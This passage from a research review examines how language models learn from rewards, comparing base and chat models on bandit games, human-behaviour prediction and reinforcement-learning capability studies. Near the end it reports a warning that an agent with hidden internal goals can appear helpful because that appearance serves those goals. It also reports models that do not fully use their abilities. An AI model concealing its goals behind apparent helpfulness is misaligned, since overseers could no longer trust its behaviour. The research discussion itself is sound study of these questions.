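The base model's internal activity shows that it processed the payouts with the neutral prompt, even when they had little effect on its choices. Hayes and colleagues recorded the 3,072 units of the final hidden layer just before each choice in the transfer test, and checked which units varied with the difference between the two machines' values. With the neutral prompt, 19% of the units tracked the difference in absolute value and 3% tracked the difference in relative value. With the comparisons, 2% tracked the absolute difference and 72% tracked the relative difference.

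The experiment did not include Gemma's chat version, so these results can't show what post-training changed. They make it less likely that post-training is the only source of the bias. Austin and colleagues similarly attribute their chat models' response to negative payouts to the scale of rewards common in pretraining text.

### Prediction errors inside Llama

A unit inside a model can track payouts without influencing the model's choice. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) looked for units in Llama 3 70B that represent prediction errors, then switched them off to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

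They used a task with two steps instead of a plain bandit. The model first chose left or right, which led to an "apple" or an "orange" state and paid nothing. It then chose left or right again and received points. To learn which first move is better, a player has to count the rewards that the move makes possible later. The temporal difference (TD) error does this:

δ = r + γ × (best value available in the next state) − Q,

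where r is the immediate reward and γ, here 0.99, slightly discounts later ones. Suppose the player expects 6 points from going left and arrives in a state where it knows that one option pays 9. The error is 0 + 0.99 × 9 − 6 = 2.9, although the move itself paid nothing. A one-step bandit has no next state, so the TD error is the same as the prediction error in the rule above.

The larger Llama model played 100 games of 30 episodes, with the moves in the first seven episodes chosen at random. It earned clearly more reward than chance and often found the best route, while the 8-billion-parameter version did no better than chance. A rule that learned from temporal-difference (TD) errors fitted the larger model's choices better than one that considered only immediate rewards. A rule that repeated frequent past actions fitted worse than chance, so the model was not merely repeating its past moves.

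The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder on each of the model's 80 layers. This is a small network that breaks a layer's activity down into features, only a few of which are active at a time. The feature most correlated with the TD error was in layer 34, with a correlation of 0.58. This somewhat overstates the match, because it is the highest correlation among thousands of features in each of 80 layers.

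The intervention is stronger evidence. When Demircan and colleagues set this one feature to zero, Llama earned significantly less and its choices fitted the TD rule less well. Setting the feature with the lowest correlation in the same layer to zero did not worsen this fit.

In another test, Llama predicted the moves of a simple learning program navigating a five-by-five grid. Llama's predictions were better when the prompt listed the true rewards instead of random ones. Switching off four TD features made the predictions much worse, while switching off unrelated features had little effect.

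Similar features appeared in a task without rewards. The prompt was a long list of words produced by a random walk through a hidden network, in which each word could be followed by four others. Llama predicted the next word with 24.3% accuracy, close to the maximum of 25%, and switching off one TD feature lowered this to 18.9%. Demircan and colleagues suggest that TD errors help a model predict text by helping it learn the broader structure of a sequence. If so, that could explain why pretraining produces them without ever rewarding a choice.

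This argument depends on Llama having been a base model. Demircan and colleagues describe it as trained only to predict the next token, which fits the base version, but they call it "Llama 3 70B" without specifying the base or Instruct checkpoint. Together, the Llama and Gemma results most likely mean that some ability to learn from rewards in the prompt exists before post-training. The ability seems limited, since Gemma needed the comparisons in words and the smaller Llama failed.

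### Predicting people's moves

In contrast to these studies, Shapira and colleagues compared matched pairs directly. They gave 120 pairs from 23 model families the histories of real games and measured how well each model predicted what a person did next. The 10,050 decisions came from four kinds of game:

- In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that loses value each round. The person accepts or rejects.
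- In persuasion, which lasts 20 rounds, a seller profits from every sale and describes a product that may be good or bad. The person decides whether to buy.
- In negotiation, the players alternate price offers. The person can accept, refuse or deal with someone else.
- In the matrix games, the person plays ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if they cooperate, or of Battle of the Sexes, where the players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

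People played against language models, or against fixed moves taken from one, but did not know this for certain. Each model's score was the correlation between the probability it gave an action, such as accepting, and what people did. The table shows how often each model in a pair scored higher.

| Game | Decisions | Base model better | Chat model better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 1,788 | 75 | 4 |
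| Persuasion | 3,180 | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 1,182 | 25 | 1 |
| Matrix games | 3,900 | 81 | 13 |
| All | 10,050 | 213 | 22 |

These 235 comparisons are about half of the 480 possible. Shapira and colleagues excluded the rest because they failed the filter for answer format or because neither model in the pair reached a correlation of 0.3. Base models also won a majority under every other filter setting they tried. The overall ratio of 9.7 to 1 fell to 5.0 to 1 when both models received plain text and to 5.3 to 1 when both received the chat template.

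In bargaining and negotiation, the base models won 105 of 108 comparisons with the chat models when the prompt asked what a human would do, and 100 of 106 when it described a selfish player. Across ten prompt wordings, they won 959 of 1,003. The chat models therefore did not lose simply because they misread the task as a request to play well.

Copying past moves could help a base model predict people in persuasion and the matrix games, because base models tend to repeat patterns in a prompt and people tend to repeat themselves. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the person's last move would be a useful baseline for these games. Copying can't explain the results in bargaining and negotiation, where an acceptance ends the game. All the person's earlier decisions in the history are therefore refusals, and a model that copied them would never predict an acceptance.

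The chat models' narrower probability distributions could also have lowered their scores. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of offer, which people accept 10%, 40%, 60% and 90% of the time. If a model predicts exactly these probabilities, its predictions have a correlation of 0.58 with individual decisions. Rounding them to 0, 0, 1 and 1 lowers the correlation to 0.50, even though the rounded predictions rank the offers almost as well.

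A loss of this size could explain the results in the matrix games, where the median gap between base and chat models ranged from 0.04 for the smallest models to 0.11 for the largest. It is too small to explain the gaps in bargaining (0.22 to 0.36) or negotiation (0.35 to 0.43).

### When chat models predict better

The result reverses when there is no history. Shapira and colleagues tested 71 pairs of base and chat models on 2,416 matrix games that people had played only once. The chat model predicted people's choices better in 57 pairs and the base model in 14, and chat models predicted better in all 12 types of game. On 1,001 choices between two lotteries, which involve no opponent, chat models predicted better in 62 comparisons and base models in 28.

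The reversal also occurs within the repeated games, as the table of wins shows.

| Game | Round one: base / chat | Later rounds: base / chat |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 32 / 61 | 82 / 4 |
| Negotiation | 33 / 39 | 56 / 1 |
| Persuasion | 23 / 30 | 31 / 8 |

The evidence that chat models are better in round one comes mainly from bargaining, because their lead in negotiation and persuasion is small enough to be due to chance. But the base models' large advantage in all three games appears only once there are past moves to take into account.

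Shapira and colleagues attribute this to a normative bias. Chat training rewards responses that raters approve of, so it moves a model's predictions towards how people think one should act. People often do act that way in a simple, one-off choice, but over several rounds they bluff, retaliate and hold grudges, and a model trained on approval underestimates this. Shapira and colleagues add that reward training narrows a model's distribution and that these disapproved moves are among those it suppresses.

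The reversal is good evidence against the simple alternative explanation that chat training damages the ability to predict people in general. It also fits a finding from the one-shot games, where people's choices had a correlation of 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could gain by changing strategy alone. The average correlation was 0.41 for chat models and 0.28 for base models.

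However, the explanation combines two standards that can conflict. Raters probably approve of cooperation, while the equilibrium of a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is to defect. Win counts don't show whether the chat models expected too much cooperation or too much defection in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Too much cooperation would support the idea that they learned what people approve of, while too much defection would mean they probably learned game theory from textbooks and worked solutions. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that one-shot games are common in training text, which could help chat models for reasons unrelated to approval.

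### Predicting a move and playing well

These results don't show that a base model would win more. Suppose the last offer in a bargaining game gives the player 20 dollars out of 100, and half of all people reject it as unfair. The best prediction is a 50% chance of acceptance. A model that accepted at random with this probability would earn 10 dollars on average, while one that always accepted would earn 20. The second model plays better if only money counts, but it predicts people's choices poorly.

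The same distinction between predicting and playing applies to bandits, where Centaur predicted people's choices better than it played. A base model's skill at interpreting an opponent's history could still help it play, since a player who anticipates retaliation can avoid it. Testing this would require matched pairs of base and chat models to choose their own moves in games where those moves affect what happens next.

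### A single risky decision

Matched pairs have also faced a choice with no history at all, the St. Petersburg game. A coin is tossed until it lands heads. The prize is 2 dollars if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. The expected prize is

(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which is infinite, yet people will pay only a small amount to play. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 models for the most they would pay. At a temperature of 0.7, all but two named a finite amount, with a median of 10 dollars.

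The researchers then changed the game to see whether the models would adjust their bids as people do. One version stops after 20 tosses, which removes the enormous prizes and lowers the expected prize to exactly 21 dollars. People should bid less than before in this version, but most models bid exactly 21. Other versions varied the player's wealth or occupation, or let the player play 100 times.

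The comparison used three pairs of Qwen3 base and chat models. At temperature 0, the chat model bid less than its base partner in 25 of 48 comparisons, the same in 18 and more in 5. Partners differed less in how their bids responded to changes in the game, with responses in the same category in 30 of 42 comparisons. Chat models were less likely to bid at a mathematical limit, such as 21 dollars, but their responses were not consistently more human-like. From base to chat models, the number of human-like responses rose from 2 to 5 at temperature 0 but fell from 3 to 1 at temperature 0.7.

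This is weak evidence about post-training. All the comparisons come from three pairs of models in one family, and the "base" model in the largest pair may be a chat model, because it lacks the "Base" label that the other two have. Huang and colleagues left out nine other pairs because the models could not calculate the game's expected value.

This result is limited, but it fits the one from repeated games. Post-training seems to change a model's default answer, such as a lower bid or a more textbook-like prediction, more than it changes what the model can work out from the prompt. To test whether this also holds for learning from payouts, researchers could give matched base and chat models the same bandit histories and compare the fitted ω and the two learning rates. If post-training only changed the default, a chat model might weigh relative payouts or unwelcome results differently from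 its base model, but an instruction to calculate the averages first should bring the two closer together.

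## Whether goal-directedness comes from pretraining or post-training

A model may be able to pursue a reward but do so only when the prompt asks for it, or it may start pursuing a reward and later lose track of it. The question of where goal-directedness comes from therefore covers three claims, which can have different answers:

- Competence: the model can pursue a reward that the prompt names.
- Default: the model pursues the reward even when the prompt names no aim.
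- Persistence: the model keeps its goal when the context changes.

### Three tests in one bandit game

Suppose machine F has paid 1 dollar in six of eight plays, machine J has paid 1 dollar in two of eight, and one round remains.

An experimenter can test competence by giving a model opposite aims. If machine F has more 1s after its name than machine J, the model should choose F when the aim is to win as much money as possible and J when the aim is to win as little as possible. A model that just favours the machine with more 1s would choose F both times. The base model gets the aim as a sentence in an unfinished transcript and the chat model gets it as an instruction, but both have to switch machines when the aim changes.

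To test whether a model seeks reward by default, the experimenter removes the stated goal from the prompt and leaves only the record of plays and payouts. A base model passes if it continues the transcript with F. A chat model passes if it answers F when the user asks only "Which machine comes next?" The test needs a control in which the machines flash green or blue instead of paying. If the model chooses the machine that more often flashes green, its earlier choice of F may have had nothing to do with money.

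To test persistence, the experimenter changes the context but keeps the goal the same. They could insert a page of unrelated text, or swap the payout rates and see whether the model moves to J over the following rounds.

The hardest version of the test for a base model is one where the experimenter has written a run of bad choices into the transcript. Suppose half the players in the training text want money and choose the better machine 90% of the time, while the other half choose at random. At the start of a game, an accurate predictor gives a 70% probability that the player will choose the better machine. After three good choices this rises to 84%, because the player probably wants money. After three bad ones it falls to 50%, because the player almost certainly chooses at random. A base model can therefore lose the goal because it predicts well. A chat model that keeps the goal would go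 back to the better machine regardless of its earlier moves.

The evidence on where each property comes from is mostly indirect, because it comes from ordinary text, maths and tool use instead of bandits.

### Prediction as a way of modelling agents

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that a network can learn about goals from text alone. A writer has beliefs about the world and desires about how it should be, forms an intention, and writes to carry it out. The training data contain only the writing, but what people write next depends on what they believe and want, so a network that represents those beliefs and desires can predict the text better.

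Andreas makes two claims about current language models. They sometimes infer partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions behind a text, and these representations then influence what they write. A small experiment illustrates both:

1. An imaginary encyclopedia has three kinds of author in equal numbers. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe both, even where they contradict each other.
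2. Each article lists ten statements from a single author and doesn't name the author's type.
3. Andreas trained a small recurrent network to predict the text of 10,000 such articles.

The network then wrote articles, of which 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% fitted a B-type author and 36% fitted only an O-type author. Andreas could identify the author's type from the network's internal activity halfway through an article with 98% accuracy. When he started the network from the average internal state for A-type articles, it wrote A-type statements 89% of the time.

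The network's articles contradicted one another, so it had no consistent beliefs of its own, but it could continue a text as a particular author would. The equivalent in a bandit game would be a base model that has no goal of its own but chooses well when it continues the transcript of a player who is trying to win money.

The encyclopedia's writers, however, have beliefs but no goals, and nothing they write brings about an outcome. Andreas also discusses a 2017 experiment by Radford and colleagues, who trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews. A single unit in the network tracked whether a review was positive, and setting this unit by hand controlled the tone of new reviews. This shows that prediction can produce a usable representation of what a writer intends to express, but praising a product is very different from choosing an arm for its reward. Andreas's examples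 of stories about people's plans are weaker evidence about pretraining because they come from text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned model.

In this account, a goal lasts only as long as the text supports it. Andreas points out that a language model isn't committed to any set of beliefs at the start, and that each sampled token adds information about the speaker. An unlucky draw early in a bandit game could therefore change what kind of player the model imitates for the rest of the game.

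Alexander (2023), in *Janus' simulators*, applies a similar view to chat models. He argues that language models are simulators that take on whatever character suits the text, and that a model remains a simulator after RLHF fixes it on one character, a helpful assistant. If so, a chat model that wins money in a bandit game does so because a helpful assistant would.

### From predictor to actor

Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, argue that post-training turns a model of the world into an agent and makes it worse at predicting. They compared Llama 2 and OLMo base models with chat versions trained with RLHF. They mainly measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, which is lower when predictions are better.

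The chat models had higher perplexity than their base models on nine collections of text, including conversations with assistants, which resemble the chat models' training data. Fine-tuning both kinds of model on the test domains did not remove the gap.

Sharper probabilities alone could raise perplexity, but they wouldn't change how a model ranks possible next words. To test whether the ranking had changed, Li and colleagues counted how many guesses Llama 2 needed to get the last word of a passage right. At 7 billion parameters, the base model needed 7.6 guesses on average and the chat model needed 10.0. At 70 billion, the base model needed 6.2 and the chat model needed 8.6. These differences show that post-training had changed the ranking.

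The chat models were much better than the base models at predicting their own text. When continuing text they had written, the chat models assigned the most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the base models.

Li and colleagues then collected 100 responses to each of 80 prompts, choosing sampling settings that gave base and chat responses a similar variety of short phrases. On average, the most common ten-token sequence still appeared in 60% of the chat responses to a prompt. Many responses also contained the same longer passages in the same order, with different text in between. Li and colleagues call these passages anchor spans and suggest that they work as an outline.

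They explain this using the standard equation for planning,

V(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)].

Here V(s) is the value of being in situation s, R(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a, P is the chance that the action leads to situation s′, and γ discounts later rewards. If every action gives the same chances of reaching each situation, planning ahead has no benefit. Part of the randomness a language model faces comes from its own sampling, so it must make its future choices predictable to carry out a plan.

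In a bandit game, narrower output could therefore help exploration. Suppose a player plans to try machine J three times before deciding between the machines. If it follows the plan with 60% probability at each step, it completes all three tries 22% of the time, compared with 97% of the time if the probability is 99%.

However, a model can be predictable without being goal-directed. For example, it might begin every answer with the same paragraph even if that paragraph serves no goal. None of Li and colleagues' tests included an outcome that the model could bring about, so the results can't show that the model chose its words for their consequences. The comparison also used finished chat models, so it doesn't identify which stage of post-training caused the change.

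Li and colleagues report a result that fits a more modest view of post-training. They trained linear predictors on the internal activations of the Llama 2 base and chat models. The base model's activations predicted the chat model's upcoming tokens better than the chat model's activations predicted the base model's. They suggest that chat models write a subset of what base models can write.

### Selecting what pretraining supplied

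A third position is that post-training selects and stabilises abilities that already exist in the base model. Alexander's account of chat models is one version. The table shows which stage would be responsible for behaviour in a bandit game under each position. The table is an interpretation, because none of the positions was originally stated in terms of these three claims.

| Position | Competence | Default | Persistence |
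|---|---|---|---|
| Models of agents | Pretraining | Depends on the prompt | Lasts while the text implies the same player |
| Predictor to actor | Partly post-training | Post-training | Post-training |
| Selection | Pretraining | Post-training | Post-training |

The positions on becoming an actor and on selection differ most over competence. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested this on maths problems. They compared base models with their "thinking" versions:

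1. They sorted the sentences in a thinking model's reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds, using a sparse autoencoder on the model's activity. Checking an earlier result is an example of such a step.
2. For each kind, they found a steering vector that pushes the base model toward that kind of sentence.
3. They let the base model solve problems while the thinking model processed the same text. Where the two models disagreed about the next token, the thinking model's activity determined which vector to add.

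On a set of school maths problems, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model scored 69.5% without steering and 95.5% with it. The version trained with reinforcement learning scored 97.2%, so steering closed 94% of the gap. On a harder set, it closed 60%.

The average recovery was about 76% across four pairs whose thinking model was trained with reinforcement learning, and 11% across four pairs whose thinking model was trained with SFT on another model's reasoning. In the reinforcement-learning pairs, steering affected only about 5% to 12% of the tokens, and random vectors made the base model worse. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already has, while SFT on a teacher's reasoning adds new ones.

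The thinking model still decided when to steer the base model, so the experiment is good evidence that the base model can carry out the steps, but not that it can organise them. In a bandit game, choosing an unfamiliar arm is trivial, and nearly all the skill is in knowing when to do it. Even if reinforcement learning teaches a model only when to take each step, it could account for most of the difference between good and poor exploration.

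The evidence is also narrow, since the tests covered only maths and all four reinforcement-learning pairs came from the Qwen2.5 family.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested the selection view by giving models many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

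Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 3%. After training, the model solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. Averaged over the two problems, the chance of success in one attempt is 45% for the trained model and 16.5% for the base model. With 128 attempts at each problem, the average chance of at least one success is 50% for the trained model and 99% for the base model.

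On maths, the models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. During one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes existing solutions more frequent but does not add new ones. Their maths experiments started from true base models, but their coding experiments started from models that had already been post-trained.

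They also raised the temperature of a trained model until its output entropy matched the base model's. The trained model still solved fewer problems than the base model when both had many attempts, so lower entropy explained only part of the gap.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and that a base model given many attempts has many chances to do so. They used another language model to check the reasoning and counted an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct. On this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model scored higher than its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

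Yue and colleagues had checked some of the base model's reasoning by hand. They found at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25 difficult school maths problems it solved, and for five of six on a harder competition set. The base model's successes were therefore not all lucky guesses, but the hand checks cover far fewer problems than Wen and colleagues' automatic checks.

Wen and colleagues also prove that rewarding correct final answers can improve reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts use correct reasoning, which leads to the right answer 90% of the time, while faulty reasoning does so 30% of the time. If right answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0, the average reward is 0.42. The training algorithm GRPO compares each attempt's reward with this average. Attempts with correct reasoning score 0.48 above it on average, and those with faulty reasoning score 0.12 below.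 Training therefore makes correct reasoning more common, even though the reward depends only on the final answer. But the model must already reason correctly some of the time, so the proof fits the view that reinforcement learning selects existing abilities better than the view that it creates new ones.

Tasks with several steps may be different. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested models that could search for information. In the most demanding questions, the second search depended on the result of the first. For example, a model might have to find a film's director before looking up the director's nationality. Each model had 64 attempts of up to five search rounds each.

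The starting model solved 77 of 100 such questions. The version trained with reinforcement learning solved 81, including five that the starting model had missed, and failed one that the starting model had solved. A version trained with supervised fine-tuning on the same 200 training questions solved only 73.

The gain over the starting model is weak evidence of a new ability, because a split of five questions to one, or a more uneven split, would occur by chance 22% of the time. The contrast with SFT is clearer, at nine questions to one. A question that the starting model could solve in 1% of attempts would also look unsolvable in 53% of batches of 64 attempts. The starting model, which Zhai and colleagues call "base", is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model.

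They also found that the improvement came mostly from how the trained model used the information it retrieved, and less from what it searched for. A bandit player that improved this way would get better at judging the arms, but not necessarily at testing them.

Experiments on combining skills suggest that reinforcement learning can extend an ability once a model has the beginnings of it. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained a model to solve chains of algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to longer chains when the SFT data contained chains of two, but brought no improvement when it didn't, even though the model could solve the individual problems. This conflicts with an earlier study, which found that reinforcement learning could teach a model to combine skills it already had.

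*Composition-RL* (2026) reports a similar extension. After reinforcement learning on problems joined in pairs, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 69% accuracy on chains of three problems, compared with 40% after training on separate problems. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), models that learned to combine given numbers to reach a target could then solve problems with more numbers than they had seen in training, and found solutions with new structures.

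*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used artificial tasks to control the training data at each stage. Models could apply their reasoning to unusual contexts only if pretraining had included a small but sufficient amount of them. Midtraining followed by reinforcement learning also outperformed reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest unfamiliar tasks.

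Whether a model counts as having an ability depends partly on how often the definition requires it to succeed. A base model that plays well in one game out of 10,000 would usually have no successes in 1,024 attempts. If training raised that rate to 90%, it could be described either as creating the ability or as making a rare one common. The distinction hardly matters for the reward earned in a bandit game, because a player gets only one attempt at each game.

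Reinforcement learning may also affect persistence. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) compared an agent after SFT with the same agent after further reinforcement learning, using 100 runs of each. The further training made the agent better at completing a task after a failed command and at checking its own work, but recovering from errors remained its weakest ability. Both versions had already had post-training, so this comparison does not include a base model.

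### What the base model must already cover

In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) study how much a pretrained model must contribute before reinforcement learning becomes practical. They use "exploration" to mean trying varied responses during training, not trying different arms within a game.

In their mathematical framework, the learning algorithm draws responses from the pretrained model and receives feedback on them. Coverage is the extent to which the pretrained model assigns probability to near-optimal responses. They prove that an algorithm can learn from little feedback even when coverage is poor, but that coverage sets a lower bound on its running time.

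A model that gives a good response with a probability of one in 1,000 will produce one after about 1,000 samples on average. If the probability is one in a trillion, finding one by sampling is hopeless, even if very little feedback would be enough to recognise it.

Foster and colleagues also present SpannerSampling, an algorithm that uses extra computation with the pretrained model to narrow the search. It needs as little feedback as possible and runs efficiently when coverage is good. They prove that methods that only change the training, and must produce a policy of the same form, can't achieve similar guarantees in a practical amount of time.

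In a two-armed bandit, a base model nearly always gives both arms some probability, so single choices are much easier to cover than a whole course of play. If a good strategy needs 20 particular choices and the base model makes each with a probability of 50%, it produces the full sequence about once in a million games. Foster and colleagues show that, under further assumptions, exploring over several turns can make the running time depend on the coverage of individual tokens instead of whole responses. Each step would then need only a choice that the model already makes half the time.

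These results apply to a simplified class of models and do not show whether a base model has goals. They are compatible with the idea that a base model can simulate many different players. Suppose 1% of those players play well. If training gives good play a reward of 1 and other play 0, with a KL weight β of 0.1, the optimum derived earlier raises the good players' share to 99.6%. The ability to play well would then come from pretraining, and reinforcement learning would make it the default. If the initial share had been one in a trillion, training would probably never have sampled any good play to reinforce.

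### Separating ability from its use

Reward alone can't show whether a player lacks an ability or fails to use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. They measure it as

GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀),

where R is the model's average reward, R₀ is the reward from random actions, and R_c is the reward the model would earn if it made full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means full use, and a score of 0 means the model does no better than chance.

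Suppose random play earns 50 dollars in a bandit game. A chat model that could earn 56 dollars earns 53, which is 3 of the 6 dollars it could gain over random play, so its score is 0.5. A base model that could earn only 52 dollars earns all 52, so its score is 1. The base model earns less but is more goal-directed on this measure.

To estimate R_c, Everitt and colleagues test the parts of a task separately. In one task, a model is given three to five blocks and has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. It can measure each block any number of times, but every measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. In a separate test, the model only has to estimate the height of one block. The researchers record its errors and simulate a player that makes similar errors but always picks the two blocks that look tallest.

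Most of the eight models tested, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, did not use their abilities fully on four tasks, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. The larger task's longer context did not explain the drop. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them.

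This resembles the insufficient exploration in bandit tasks. The models could gather evidence but stopped too early, so getting them to use the strategy they had might help more than teaching them a better one. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" raised its performance, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

All eight models were chat models, although Everitt and colleagues call them "base models" when describing agents built on top of them, so the study can't show whether goal-directedness came from pretraining or post-training. Its prompts also always stated a goal, so it didn't test how the models behave without one. The models took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task, which is closer to a failure of persistence.

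Everitt and colleagues warn that the measure depends on models doing their best in the separate ability tests. This would be a particular problem for base models. Suppose the base model in the example could earn 56 dollars but responded to the ability test by writing more questions instead of answers. The experimenter would underestimate its ability at 52 dollars and give it a perfect score for goal-directedness instead of its true score of 0.33.

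### Imitation and failure to take up the task

A base model that earns little in a bandit game may not be pursuing reward. In Hayes and colleagues' study, for example, the Gemma 7B base model's internal activity tracked payouts even when they barely affected its choices. Adding finished games to the prompt can make the task clearer, but it also influences what kind of player the model imitates. The model can copy the strategy if the games show good play, but if they show random play, an accurate predictor will predict more random play.

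A better prompt would include finished games with different stated aims, such as one player who wants the most money and another who wants the least. The model would then continue a game with a third aim, such as finishing with exactly 7 dollars. A player who already has 7 dollars should choose the machine that is less likely to pay, to avoid going over. The player who wants the least money would also choose that machine, but would do so at any total. A model that chooses correctly across many totals has probably connected the aim to the payouts, because it can't succeed by copying either example.

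Conversely, high reward does not show that a model has its own goal, because it may be imitating a sensible player. If the model responds correctly to every change in aim and payouts, whether it is imitating a player or pursuing its own goal matters little within that game, but it matters more when the experimenter changes the description of the player. Given the same history and aim, a base model should choose differently for "a careful statistician" and "a bored child". If a chat model has a stable goal of its own, such descriptions should affect its choices much less when the user has asked it to win. If its choices change as much as the base model's, that would support Alexander's view that it is still simulating a character.

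Even stable, successful play does not show which goal a model is pursuing. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a system with different internal goals can still appear competent and helpful because that appearance serves those goals. A chat model might choose the best arm to win money or to give an answer the user will like. To distinguish these goals, an experimenter could have the user ask the model to win as much money as possible but mention that machine J is their favourite, when machine F has paid more.
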